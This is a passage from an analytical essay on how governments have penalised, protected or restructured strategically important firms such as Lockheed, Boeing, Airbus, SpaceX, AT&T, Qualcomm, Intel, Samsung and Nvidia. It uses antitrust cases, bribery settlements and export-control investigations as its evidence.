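The scandal led Congress to pass the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, and in 1995 Lockheed pleaded guilty to breaking it. The company had paid $1 million to an Egyptian member of parliament for help in selling three transport planes. Los Angeles Times' *Lockheed Agrees to Pay Record Fine* (1995) put the penalties at $24.8 million, which FlightGlobal described as twice the profit on the sale. The State Department reviewed Lockheed's proposed exports after the indictment but did not delay any. The company, by then Lockheed Martin, also avoided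 suspension and debarment from government contracting, according to Aviation Week's *LOCKHEED MARTIN CORP*.

### Lina Khan's warning about Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and in January 2024 a door panel blew out of another in flight. That March Lina Khan, who enforced antitrust law as chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), called Boeing the "single best example" of how a national champion strategy can be catastrophic, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC’s Khan Says Boeing Monopoly Makes It ‘Too Big to Fail’* (2024).

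Khan traced Boeing's trouble to 1997, when the FTC let it buy McDonnell Douglas, its last American competitor in large airliners. She argued that Boeing then had less reason to improve its aircraft and began to treat its skilled workers as a cost. Boeing also became so important that foreign governments could use their orders to influence American policy. Mintz's *FTC Chair Khan* (2024) recounts how she applied the lesson to AI. She said that America had gained the personal computer and much else by suing IBM and AT&T, while the champions that Europe and Japan protected fell behind.

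The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that had just published "Boeing Is Too Important to Fail", replied within two weeks. Its *Lina Khan’s Defective Critique of Boeing as “National Champion”* (2024) points out that Boeing still had to compete with Airbus, whose market share had doubled in a decade to about a third by 1997 and kept rising. ITIF found more merit in a popular theory that the merger changed Boeing's culture, because cost-cutting managers from McDonnell Douglas replaced people who had risen through engineering.

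ITIF is right that Boeing did not become a monopoly, although airlines can't switch suppliers quickly when Boeing and Airbus both have years of orders to fill. But Khan's conclusion doesn't depend entirely on competition. The Pentagon supported the merger to preserve McDonnell Douglas's military work. If the merger also put the wrong managers in charge of building airliners, a decision the government favoured for strategic reasons still contributed to the damage.

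The FTC said in 1997 that it was not creating a national champion when it approved Boeing's purchase of McDonnell Douglas. The majority called the argument for one "almost certainly a delusion" and allowed the purchase because airlines had nearly stopped considering McDonnell Douglas aircraft. Commissioner Mary Azcuenaga dissented, noting that the company had won 4% of the previous year's orders and had a $7 billion backlog. She thought its bids still put pressure on Boeing and Airbus.

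McDonnell Douglas was weak partly because its DC-10 had competed with Lockheed's TriStar for the same customers in the 1970s. According to ITIF, neither aircraft succeeded commercially, and Lockheed left the airliner market in 1981. The 1971 Lockheed rescue may therefore have helped weaken the competition its supporters wanted to save.

Boeing's national champion status helped it most in Brussels. When the European Commission, which had Airbus to protect, threatened to block the merger, the Pentagon sent an Air Force general to explain its military importance, and the White House prepared possible retaliation. The Commission approved the deal after Boeing gave up exclusive supply contracts with American, Continental and Delta, according to CNNfn's *EC clears Boeing's merger* (1997). The FTC majority had called the same contracts "potentially troubling" but had only promised to watch them.

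### The 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies on manufacturers' employees to carry out some safety checks on its behalf. It does this with other companies too, so it wasn't favouring Boeing, but the practice left the FAA dependent on Boeing for knowledge of Boeing's aircraft.

The Democratic majority of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the crashes for 18 months. Its *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) attributes them to engineers' faulty assumptions, managers' lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". In several cases, the Boeing employees checking the aircraft for the FAA did not pass on important safety information, Business Jet Traveler reports. One raised concerns inside the company in 2016, but the FAA didn't hear about them and Boeing did not change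 the design enough. Boeing also withheld information about how quickly pilots would react to a failure. The committee considered this inexcusable, although no rule required Boeing to disclose it.

In January 2021 Boeing signed a deferred prosecution agreement on a charge of conspiring to defraud the United States by misleading the FAA. It agreed to pay $2.5 billion, of which only $243.6 million was a criminal penalty, according to JD Supra (2021). Another $500 million went to the victims' families. The remaining $1.77 billion, about 70% of the total, compensated airlines that were Boeing's own customers, some of which could have sued for it anyway. The Justice Department did not require an independent monitor, because it thought the misconduct came from particular individuals and had not spread through the company, PubKGroup reports.

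After the door panel blew out, prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up a proper compliance programme. In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty and accept an independent monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December, partly because it required the government to consider diversity when choosing the monitor.

The victims' families had opposed the plea deal as too lenient, but its rejection helped Boeing. Boeing and prosecutors renegotiated for six months, during which Trump returned to office, and by late May 2025 prosecutors had dropped both the plea and the charge, according to Fortune (2025). The new non-prosecution agreement required Boeing to pay or invest $1.1 billion, including $445 million more for the families. It also let Boeing choose its own compliance consultant, Fortune (2025) reported in November.

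O'Connor dismissed the case on 6 November 2025. According to FlightGlobal, he agreed with the families that the deal did not secure enough accountability to keep passengers safe, but said he had no authority to refuse the dismissal for that reason. In *Boeing DPA Drama Comes To A Close*, Sack (2025) says the case shows how much discretion prosecutors have and how little judges can do about it.

Experts cited by Fortune (2025) said a conviction could have put Boeing's federal contracts at risk. That may have made prosecutors cautious, but Lockheed's guilty plea in 1995 shows that the government could have convicted Boeing and kept buying from it. The country's dependence on Boeing is an even weaker explanation for why prosecutors dropped the independent monitor, who would hardly have slowed production. The Justice Department had demanded both a guilty plea and a monitor in 2024, when the country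 depended on Boeing just as much. The change of administration and the collapse of the plea deal explain the lighter outcome better.

Boeing's support in Congress, too, comes partly from jobs and not only from dependence. The Trump administration wanted to phase out the Space Launch System, a Moon rocket that Boeing helps to build, along with the Orion capsule. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2025 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, where the programme supports many jobs, led a successful push to restore about $6.7 billion. Most Republicans were supporting the president's other priorities at the time.

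### Airbus

European governments created Airbus as a consortium in 1970 and supported it with launch aid, in which a government lends the company part of the cost of developing an aircraft and the company repays the loan from sales. If the aircraft sells badly, taxpayers bear much of the loss. In 1997 governments were still providing around 30% of launch costs.

ITIF doubts that Airbus could have entered the market without subsidies, which is plausible given the cost of developing an airliner. Boeing stayed in the market, although it withdraws in the textbook subsidy example, and ITIF thinks McDonnell Douglas suffered instead. ITIF also believes Airbus improved over the following decades partly because its sponsors interfered less in its decisions.

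In 2004 the United States challenged the aid at the World Trade Organization (WTO), and the European Union responded with a case about American support for Boeing. The WTO found that both sides had broken its rules. ITIF mentions only the ruling against Europe and describes Boeing's benefits from military research as indirect. The WTO allowed the United States to put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year, and the EU to put them on about $4 billion of American goods. The tariffs also covered wine, cheese and spirits, so people outside the aircraft industry paid for part of the dispute. In 2021 the two sides suspended the tariffs for five years.

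A bribery case cost Airbus itself much more directly. According to the US Department of Justice, the company ran a scheme from at least 2008 until at least 2015 to win sales by bribing officials and airline executives. In January 2020 it agreed to pay about €3.6 billion to settle investigations in three countries. Britain received €991 million. The Serious Fraud Office, which prosecuted the British part, puts France's share at €2.08 billion and America's at €526 million. JD Supra reports that the French and British settlements were the largest their agencies had ever reached.

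The settlement shows that a government can heavily fine its own champion. However, £491 million of the £830 million that Airbus paid in Britain was profits it had to give up rather than punishment. The penalty also cost the French government less than other shareholders. France owned about 11% of Airbus, so its share of the loss was about €0.4 billion, while its treasury received more than €2 billion.

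Airbus still avoided a conviction, which could have shut it out of public contracts in the European Union. Dame Victoria Sharp, the judge who approved the British agreement, found that bribery had been "endemic in two core business areas", according to City AM's *Airbus agrees to pay record €991m UK fine*. She nevertheless held in *SFO v Airbus SE* (Sharp, 2020) that the settlement was in the interests of justice. The authorities treated Airbus much as the United States had treated Boeing, but Airbus paid nearly $4 billion, about sixteen times Boeing's criminal penalty in 2021.

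### SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX launches most of the American government's satellites and carries its astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA also paid Boeing to develop a crew capsule so that it would not have to rely on one company. But Boeing's capsule developed faults on its first crewed flight in 2024, and the two astronauts aboard had to come home in a SpaceX capsule.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, left his government post in May 2025 and began attacking the president's budget bill. On 5 June Trump suggested ending the government's contracts with Musk's companies, according to Scientific American's *The Trump-Musk Fight Could Have Huge Consequences for U.S. Space Programs*. Musk replied that SpaceX would start retiring the capsule NASA relied on, but withdrew the threat within hours.

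Four days later an official at the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, asked the Pentagon, NASA and other agencies for "scorecards" on their SpaceX contracts. Each scorecard was to list a contract's value and any competitors who could do the work, according to *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025), a summary of a Wall Street Journal story. Officials wanted to know how easily they could replace the company, which is the main question in the model of a credible threat. They decided most contracts were essential to the Pentagon and NASA, as Semafor's *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025) also reports.

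The story relied on unnamed sources, but it is unusually direct evidence that the government's dependence on a company protected it. Other explanations are possible. Trump and Musk were arguing less by then, and SpaceX could have gone to court if the government had cancelled contracts to punish Musk for his opinions. Nobody had accused the company of an offence, so the episode doesn't show how officials would have treated it if it had committed one.

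Officials had more freedom over future work. *White House reviewing SpaceX contracts as Trump-Musk spat loses steam*, a Fox Business article relaying a Reuters report, puts SpaceX's federal contracts at about $22 billion and says the Pentagon was considering a smaller role for the company in the planned Golden Dome missile defence system. A government can refuse a supplier new work without losing anything it already has, though it may have to accept a worse product or a later delivery.

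SpaceX also owns xAI (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*). It completed the purchase in February 2026, according to Nevada records cited in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Merges SpaceX and xAI in Deal Valued at $1.25 Trillion*. The companies' boards valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, To Vima reports. xAI's shareholders received 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each xAI share, and some executives could take about $75.46 a share in cash instead, according to Domain-b's *SpaceX Acquires xAI in Record-Setting $1.25 Trillion Deal*.

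xAI, a frontier AI company, therefore now belongs to SpaceX, which the government can't easily replace. A fine on xAI would hurt SpaceX's owners without stopping a launch. Banning the whole group would be much harder than banning xAI alone, because xAI has several American competitors. But the government could still exclude only the AI business, and the merger also lets officials offer or withhold future launch contracts to press xAI to change a model.

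### Whether only fines survive

The four cases fit the prediction fairly well for contracts. Lockheed, Boeing and Airbus paid large sums for serious misconduct without losing their existing government work, and SpaceX kept its contracts after a president threatened them. The prediction fits milder sanctions less well. Boeing avoided a monitor that the government could have imposed with little harm to itself, and Airbus paid much more than Boeing although Europe depended on Airbus at least as much as the United States depended on Boeing. Differences in law and in prosecutors' willingness to act probably explain these exceptions.

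An earlier Boeing case is better evidence that having another supplier matters. In 2003 the Air Force found that Boeing had obtained thousands of pages of Lockheed Martin's documents while the two were competing for launch contracts. It suspended three Boeing space units from new government work for about 20 months and took away seven launches, worth roughly $1 billion. It could do this because Lockheed Martin had a rocket that could carry most of the same satellites. In 2006 the two companies merged their launch businesses with the government's approval. The Air Force then had no other company to launch its large satellites until it certified SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket in 2015, and none to launch the heaviest ones until it certified the more powerful Falcon Heavy, which first flew in 2018.

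## Telecoms champions: AT&T and the contest over 5G

In the 1950s AT&T was the largest private company in the world. It ran most of America's telephones and worked on the country's weapons. The Justice Department tried twice to break it up, and defence officials objected both times. They prevented a breakup in 1956 but failed to in 1982, so the company is a good test of whether a government can restructure a champion it depends on.

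### The 1949 suit

AT&T and its subsidiaries, known as the Bell System, controlled 98% of long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of local ones, according to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017). AT&T's local companies bought all their equipment from another subsidiary, Western Electric, which had over 90% of the market. Bell Labs, the system's research arm, invented the transistor in 1947.

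In January 1949 the Justice Department accused AT&T of shutting out other equipment makers through exclusive contracts and by refusing to license patents. It asked the court to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies. It also wanted AT&T to buy equipment through competitive bidding and license its patents on reasonable terms.

The Defense Department had reasons to care about the outcome. Bell Labs had helped invent the Allies' best radar in the Second World War, and AT&T managed Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory. In early 1952 AT&T got the case frozen with the Pentagon's support, on the grounds that the Korean War effort needed the company. After President Eisenhower took office in 1953, AT&T lobbied the government to drop the case.

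Attorney General Herbert Brownell asked AT&T to suggest concessions that would cause it "no real injury". Defense Secretary Charles Wilson wrote to Brownell that separating Western Electric would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". In June 1954 AT&T submitted a list of terms it could accept. The only significant one was patent licensing. The Justice Department agreed to similar terms eighteen months later.

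The two sides settled in January 1956 with a consent decree, an agreement that a court enforces without deciding whether the defendant broke the law. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license its 7,820 existing patents without royalties and later ones for a reasonable fee. It also had to stay out of every business except telecoms and government work. In return, companies that used the free patents had to license their own to AT&T for a reasonable fee, as Broadcasting Telecasting reported at the time.

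A House subcommittee concluded in 1959 that the decree was "devoid of merit". It blamed the Pentagon's lobbying and Brownell's lack of interest in pursuing the company. Stanley Barnes, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, defended the decree because he thought it was enough to confine AT&T to a business whose prices the government regulated.

Barnes's defence depended on the regulators knowing what fair prices were. History of Computer Communications' *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit* recounts that the Justice Department asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for advice in 1955. Bernard Strassburg, an FCC staff lawyer, drafted a reply and admitted in one paragraph that nobody at the agency knew whether Western Electric's prices were as low as competition would make them, but the commissioners deleted that paragraph.

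The defence argument is probably why AT&T kept Western Electric, since the Justice Department dropped its main demand without having lost in court. But AT&T might have got a mild settlement even without the Pentagon's help, because the new administration was friendlier to business and Barnes wanted to clear a backlog of 144 antitrust cases.

### What the free patents did for innovation

The decree gave economists an unusual chance to study patents because it opened up a huge collection of them without changing AT&T's structure. Watzinger and colleagues measured how often other companies' later patents cited Bell patents, since inventors have to cite the work they build on. They compared 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 others from the same year and technology class that had the same number of citations before 1949.

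The two groups of patents attracted similar numbers of citations until 1954. Bell's patents attracted more from 1955, when companies may already have known that free licences were coming. Over five years the increase was 17%, or about 1,000 citations. Young and small companies and individual inventors increased their citations by 32%, and large, old companies by about 6%. The economists valued the additional patents at up to $5.7 billion in today's money.

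They found no increase in innovation in telecoms, the industry the government had sued to open up. A rival could now use Bell's technology to make a telephone, but AT&T's local companies would still buy from Western Electric and refuse to connect anyone else's product. About 58% of the patents were mainly useful in other industries, where AT&T didn't control the customers. In the published version of the study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) describe the increase as lasting but again find it only outside telecoms.

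The 17% covers only inventions that built on Bell's patents, and citations are a rough measure because patent examiners add some of them. The ban on AT&T entering other industries may explain part of the difference by encouraging newcomers, but probably not all of it, because companies that built on the comparison patents benefited from the ban too. AT&T had also licensed some technology, including the transistor, fairly freely before 1956, usually for 1% to 6% of the sales price. The patent licence was therefore a useful penalty that did not harm the Pentagon's interests, but a poor substitute for a break-up.

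### The second suit

By the early 1970s MCI was offering long-distance calls by microwave radio, but it could reach customers only through AT&T's local lines. AT&T refused some of the connections MCI needed. It also resisted letting customers attach other companies' equipment to their lines, even after the FCC ruled against it. Thomas Kauper, who ran the Antitrust Division, recalls in *The AT&T Case* (Kauper 2009) that FCC officials privately called the company "unregulatable" and told him that only AT&T's own employees fully understood it. His division had trouble hiring outside economists because so many had ties to Bell Labs.

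The Department of Justice sued AT&T in November 1974 and asked for "substantial divestiture". According to History of Computer Communications, AT&T contested the suit's legality, delayed it and appealed to Congress. The company argued that the 1956 settlement had approved its structure and that only the FCC had authority over the matter. Judge Harold Greene rejected the second argument in 1978, and the trial began in 1981.

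President Reagan had just taken office. His Defense Secretary, Caspar Weinberger, urged the Justice Department to drop the case because the armed forces relied on AT&T's network to command their nuclear weapons. Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige also wanted it dropped, and a cabinet task force that excluded the Justice Department recommended dismissal. Attorney General William French Smith had recused himself because of his past ties to an AT&T subsidiary. That left the decision to William Baxter, the new head of the Antitrust Division.

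Baxter had already turned down a settlement that would have made AT&T give up three local companies and 40% of Western Electric. He promised to litigate the case "to the eyeballs", according to Time's *The Justice Department ends its antitrust cases with AT&T and IBM*. Reagan could have overruled him, but James Baker, the White House chief of staff, worried about the political cost of a president ordering the case dismissed so soon after Watergate.

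In September, after hearing the government's evidence, the judge refused to dismiss the case. He found that the government had shown antitrust violations on every part of its case, though AT&T had not yet presented its defence (Greene, 1981, *United States v. American Tel. & Tel. Co*). The company now expected to lose. It also worried about a bill in Congress that might have been worse than Baxter's offer, according to *History of Computer Communications*.

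AT&T agreed in January 1982 to give up its 22 local telephone companies, which became seven independent regional companies on 1 January 1984. It kept its long-distance network, Western Electric and Bell Labs. American Heritage's *Breaking Connection* notes that the settlement also released AT&T from the 1956 limits on its business, which allowed it to sell computers.

### Why the Pentagon won once and lost once

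Rival suppliers explain part of the difference between 1949 and 1981. In 1949 almost no company besides AT&T made telephone equipment on a large scale, while by 1981 several sold long-distance calls or switching equipment. These rivals were still much too small to replace AT&T for the armed forces, but they made it harder to argue that only a single company could run a telephone system, and their complaints supplied much of the government's evidence.

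The court made a bigger difference. No court had ruled on the evidence when Brownell settled the first case, so he could trade away the break-up in private. After Greene's opinion, Reagan would have been dropping a case the government was winning. Kauper suspects that Greene wrote it so firmly partly to help the Justice Department against the rest of the administration.

Baxter's determination mattered because Brownell had faced similar pressure and given in. But Baxter was in charge by luck. Smith was not free to decide the case, and Kauper thinks Smith would probably have dismissed it. Kauper had filed the suit and knew Baxter, so he may give himself and Baxter too much credit, but the cabinet's opposition to the case was public.

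The remedy may have been the most important difference. The government's 1949 plan would have divided the company that made equipment for the armed forces. In 1982 AT&T kept the laboratories, factories and long-distance lines that the Pentagon most valued. The company drafted the reorganisation itself and had nearly two years to carry it out. The settlement also required the local companies to set up a single point of contact for national security and emergencies. The break-up hardly interrupted the service, although a break-up is normally the most disruptive sanction.

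In a sense, the Pentagon lost only part of the argument. The Justice Department had asked for the separation of Western Electric from AT&T in 1974, as it had in 1949, and again failed to get it. Baxter left the two together for his own reason. He wanted to separate the regulated local monopolies from businesses that could face competition, an aim that happened to be compatible with the Pentagon's.

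After the break-up, long-distance prices fell and customers had more choice, though many were confused at first. Kauper credits the break-up with some of these gains but admits he doesn't know whether a less disruptive remedy would have worked. No serious failure of military communications followed.

Critics of the break-up can point out that when the Chinese company Huawei became the world's largest maker of network equipment, the United States had no large producer of its own to compete with it. AT&T had spun off Western Electric and most of Bell Labs in 1996 as Lucent, which merged with a French company in 2006 and now belongs to Finland's Nokia. But it is hard to blame Baxter for Lucent's troubles, because AT&T chose to create the company twelve years after the break-up, and the troubles owed a lot to the collapse of the technology boom in 2001.

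### T-Mobile, Sprint and the race to 5G

Huawei's success made 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, a subject of rivalry with China several years before ChatGPT appeared. In April 2018 T-Mobile and Sprint, the third and fourth largest American mobile operators, announced a merger worth about $26 billion. They argued that together they could build a nationwide 5G network faster than either could alone, and that this would help the United States lead the world in 5G.

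The network part of this argument was reasonable. Sprint owned a lot of medium-frequency spectrum, which carries 5G well, but had little money to use it. T-Mobile had more money and better coverage. But T-Mobile had already promised to build a nationwide 5G network on its own by 2020, so the merger could at most have made that network better or quicker to build.

The connection with China was weaker, because the security worry was about who made the equipment, and neither T-Mobile nor Sprint made any. Both were also mostly foreign-owned, T-Mobile by Germany's Deutsche Telekom and Sprint by Japan's SoftBank. They could use the race argument even though they weren't national champions in any strict sense.

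Ajit Pai, the FCC's chairman, endorsed the merger in May 2019 and cited American leadership in 5G as one of his reasons. The Justice Department approved it that July on condition that the companies sell Sprint's prepaid business and some spectrum to Dish, a satellite television company, which would build a new fourth network. A group of states sued to stop the deal, but Judge Victor Marrero ruled against them in February 2020.

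| Promise or condition | What followed |
|---|---|
| 5G for 97% of Americans within three years | T-Mobile reported about 98% in 2023 |
| More jobs from the first day | The companies had about 80,000 employees before the merger and 67,000 at the end of 2023 |
| No price rises for three years | T-Mobile raised the price of some older plans in 2024, after the promise had expired |
| Dish as a fourth national network | Dish built a network, but its parent agreed in 2025 to sell much of its spectrum to AT&T and SpaceX |

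T-Mobile built a network that independent tests have often rated the fastest in the country. Whether this made the United States the leader in 5G depends on the measure. China had more than three million 5G base stations by the end of 2023, far more than the United States. AT&T and Verizon also built national 5G networks without merging, though they were slower to get suitable spectrum.

The race argument probably helped most at the FCC, which decides whether a merger serves the public interest and can count almost any benefit. Marrero decided the states' case on competition grounds. He thought that Sprint was too weak to remain a serious competitor, that T-Mobile would go on competing hard, and that Dish would replace Sprint. His prediction about Dish was wrong. He also gave some weight to the federal agencies' approval, so the race argument may have influenced him indirectly.

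### Qualcomm and the two halves of the government

The American company Qualcomm designs modem chips, which connect phones to mobile networks, and owns patents that every phone maker needs. From 2006 to 2016 it had more than 90% of the market for one type of modem chip, and it refused to sell chips to any phone maker that hadn't licensed its patents. Phone makers paid the royalty on all their phones, even those with a competitor's chip.

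The FTC sued Qualcomm in January 2017. In May 2019 Judge Lucy Koh ruled that the company had broken antitrust law and ordered it to renegotiate its licences around the world. She found that its royalties acted as a surcharge on competitors' chips.

Suppose, for illustration, that Qualcomm and a competitor each sell a chip for $20, and that Qualcomm collects a $10 royalty whichever chip a phone maker buys. The phone maker pays $30 either way. If Qualcomm cuts its chip to $18 and raises the royalty to $12, its own chip still costs the phone maker $30, but the competitor's now costs $32. Qualcomm earns as much as before, while the competitor has to cut its price to keep the sale. Intel, which was trying to sell modem chips to Apple, made a similar argument.

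Qualcomm asked the appeals court to suspend most of the order while it appealed. The Justice Department sided with Qualcomm against the FTC, another federal agency. Two officials supplied sworn statements for the Justice Department's *United States' Statement of Interest Concerning Qualcomm's Motion for Partial Stay* (2019). Ellen Lord, who oversaw the Pentagon's purchasing, said the Pentagon couldn't replace Qualcomm's role in 5G in the short term. She predicted that China would try to fill any gap Qualcomm left in the bodies that set 5G standards. Max Everett, the Energy Department's chief information officer, said his department used Qualcomm's chips in systems that protected its sites.

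The two officials argued that the order would reduce Qualcomm's royalties, which would lead it to spend less on research and lose influence over 5G standards to Chinese companies. Each step is plausible, but neither official estimated how much Qualcomm would cut its research. Lord also warned only against measures that "inappropriately" limited the company, and the court had to decide whether Koh's order did that. Lord said the Pentagon didn't mind which American company led in 5G, so a remedy that helped Intel could also have served its purpose, but Intel had already announced that it was leaving the smartphone modem business.

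The FTC (2019) replied that Qualcomm's request "fails on all fronts", but the Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended the disputed parts of the order in August 2019. In *FTC v. Qualcomm Incorporated* (2019), the judges first explained their doubts about Koh's legal reasoning and then said that Qualcomm couldn't easily undo renegotiated contracts if it later won. They mentioned the security warnings last, as one sign that the government was divided about the public interest. The warnings helped Qualcomm, but the judges would quite likely have suspended the order without them.

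A different panel of the same court reversed Koh's ruling a year later. Callahan (2020) wrote the panel's opinion in *FTC v. Qualcomm*, which relied entirely on antitrust law and did not discuss national security. She held that Qualcomm had no duty to license its patents to other chipmakers, and the FTC itself conceded that Koh was wrong on this point. The royalty was the same whichever chip a phone maker bought, so in her view it didn't distort competition between chips. She also held that moving part of the chip's price into the royalty was not illegal, because the Supreme Court had held that a similar claim fails unless the company is selling below cost.

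Qualcomm won the appeal on legal grounds, though one can also disagree with her about the economics. The security argument mainly helped bring the Justice Department into the case, though the department also had its own legal objections to Koh's ruling. The FTC gave up in March 2021. Because the disputed parts of the order were suspended until the reversal, nobody can tell whether they would have weakened Qualcomm or helped China. Competition eventually came from Apple, which bought most of Intel's modem business in 2019 and put its own modem in an iPhone in 2025.

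## Semiconductor champions: Sematech, Intel, Samsung and Nvidia

American chipmakers competed with Japan long before the present race with China. They dominated the market for memory chips in the 1970s, but by the mid-1980s Japanese companies had overtaken them, and Intel gave up making memory chips in 1985. A Pentagon advisory panel warned in 1987 that American weapons would soon depend on foreign suppliers.

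### An industry that gave up its subsidy

Fourteen American chipmakers, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, set up a consortium called Sematech in 1987 to research manufacturing methods. The Pentagon paid $100 million a year, and the members together paid about as much. Each company owed 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million.

The members were competitors and didn't want to share their best production methods, so Sematech soon concentrated on helping the American companies that supplied their equipment. That didn't always work. GCA, which built machines that print circuits onto silicon, closed in 1993 despite Sematech's support.

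By 1993 American chipmakers again had the largest share of the world market. In a 1986 trade agreement, Japan had promised to stop its companies from selling chips below cost and to buy more foreign chips. South Korean companies were undercutting the Japanese in memory chips, and Intel had moved into microprocessors, where it had little Japanese competition. These changes explain the American recovery at least as well as Sematech does, though its supporters gave it much of the credit.

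*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) compared Sematech's members with other American chipmakers and estimated that Sematech led its members to cut their total research spending by about $300 million a year. The members may have stopped paying separately for the same experiments. In that case each dollar bought more research, and the members had good reason to fund Sematech themselves. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against the subsidy than against the consortium. If public money had paid for research that companies neglected because rivals could copy it, the members' spending should have risen. The comparison is imperfect because the other chipmakers were mostly smaller.

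Some of those smaller companies objected. T. J. Rodgers, who ran Cypress Semiconductor, complained that the minimum fee kept small chipmakers out while members got early use of equipment developed partly with taxpayers' money.

In 1994 Sematech's board announced that it would stop taking federal money after 1996. By then the government had spent more than $800 million. The members continued the work and paid for it themselves, as Irwin and Klenow's reasoning would predict, and later admitted foreign companies.

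Ending Sematech's subsidy was fairly easy. Congress had at first promised the money for only five years, the member companies already paid half, and no company's survival depended on the rest. The industry had also recovered. Nobody knows whether Congress would have stopped paying if Japan had still been ahead.

### The government's stake in Intel

By the 2020s Intel had fallen behind Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung, but it was still the only American company trying to manufacture the most advanced processors. Officials who feared a Chinese attack on Taiwan didn't want to rely on TSMC. Intel lost $18.8 billion in 2024. Late that year the Biden administration awarded it up to $7.9 billion under the CHIPS Act for factories in four states, and roughly $3 billion more to make chips for the armed forces.

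On 7 August 2025 President Trump wrote that Intel's new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, was "highly CONFLICTED and must resign, immediately". Reuters had reported that Tan had invested in hundreds of Chinese technology companies, some with links to the Chinese military. Tan had also run Cadence, a chip-design software company, when it illegally sold its products to a Chinese military university. Cadence pleaded guilty over the sales in July 2025. Prosecutors did not charge Tan, who said he had always met the highest legal and ethical standards. Four days after the post, Trump met Tan at the White House and then praised him.

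On 22 August Intel agreed to sell the government 433.3 million shares, a 9.9% stake, for $8.9 billion. The government paid $20.47 a share when the market price was $24.80, a discount of $4.33 a share, or about $1.9 billion in total. It paid with $5.7 billion in unpaid factory grants and $3.2 billion from the military programme, all of which it had already promised to Intel.

The deal disciplined Intel in the sense that the company had to hand over shares for money it had expected as a grant. Trump said that Tan had come in wanting to keep his job and ended up giving the country $10 billion. But Tan stayed, and the announced terms did not mention the Chinese investments that had prompted the complaint against him. The government also promised to vote with Intel's board on most questions, giving up much of the influence over managers that a large shareholder normally has.

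The government's investment in Intel was a rescue only in a limited sense, because it added no new money. But Intel did get the rest of its factory grants sooner, without first reaching construction milestones. The government also gave up its right to reclaim the $2.2 billion in grants it had already paid, or to share in the profits from them. Having a public shareholder may also have reassured customers and lenders. Lockheed had accepted tougher terms than Intel for its loan guarantee in 1971.

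The episode looks most like a renegotiated subsidy in which the shareholders, but not the managers, gave something up. The shareholders don't seem to have minded much, since Intel's share price rose on the day of the announcement. The government got one lasting form of control. If Intel sells a majority of its manufacturing business within five years, the government can buy another 5% of the company at $20 a share, which gives Intel a reason to keep the factories that Washington wants.

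### Samsung's pardon

South Korea imprisoned the head of its most important company, going further than the United States did with Intel. Lee Jae-yong led Samsung, a conglomerate that accounts for roughly a fifth of the country's exports. In August 2017 a court in Seoul sentenced him to five years for bribery. He had paid a friend of President Park Geun-hye to win government support for a merger that tightened his family's control of the group. An appeals court halved and suspended the sentence in 2018, but the Supreme Court ordered a retrial, and in January 2021 Lee returned to prison with a sentence of two and a half years.

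President Moon Jae-in's government released Lee on parole that August, after he had served about 18 months in total. As a candidate, Moon had promised not to pardon people for serious corruption. His justice minister said the government had considered the pandemic's economic effects in making the decision, and Moon's office said many people hoped Lee would help the country with semiconductors and vaccines.

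Lee was still under a five-year restriction on employment at Samsung. Moon's conservative successor, Yoon Suk-yeol, removed it with a pardon in August 2022. The justice ministry said Lee and the other pardoned business leaders could help overcome an economic crisis by investing in technology and creating jobs.

Samsung's results count against that argument. Samsung Electronics made a record profit in 2017, although Lee spent most of the year in jail. A boom in memory chips explains the profit, but the company clearly didn't need him from day to day. His supporters replied that only the owner could commit to investments as large as chipmaking requires. Eleven days after his parole, Samsung announced a three-year plan to invest 240 trillion won, or about $205 billion. The company may have been waiting for Lee, or it may have wanted to reward the government for releasing him.

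The pardon was public, and polls found that most South Koreans supported it. Lee's father, Lee Kun-hee, had also received two presidential pardons, in 1997 and 2009. The head of a conglomerate could reasonably expect a pardon, a personal version of the soft budget constraint.

### Nvidia's lost customer

Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use to train AI models. Its chief executive and co-founder, Jensen Huang, was arguably the country's favourite executive in 2026. Trump gave him the National Medal of Science on 8 October, according to a photograph caption in Mollman's *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*. By the end of that month, Huang was in serious trouble over a customer in Singapore.

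According to Scribner (2026), in *What we know about the mystery woman*, the customer, Megaspeed, rented out computing power and had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips. American investigators suspected that it was helping Chinese companies get around export controls. The Jerusalem Post's *US investigates Nvidia partner Megaspeed over China spy suspicions*, a Reuters story, reports that the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, while American agents inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

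The departments published this account only on 16 November 2026, when Congress was already criticising them. Scribner cites a New York Times report that the case moved to the Justice Department after Nvidia contacted officials about it. Nvidia may have influenced the move, but it probably would not have asked for one that put criminal prosecutors in charge.

In late October 2026 The New York Times reported that American authorities had concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang. On the weekend of 7 November he admitted the relationship in a letter to employees, without naming her. Nvidia's board began an investigation.

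### Eleven days in November

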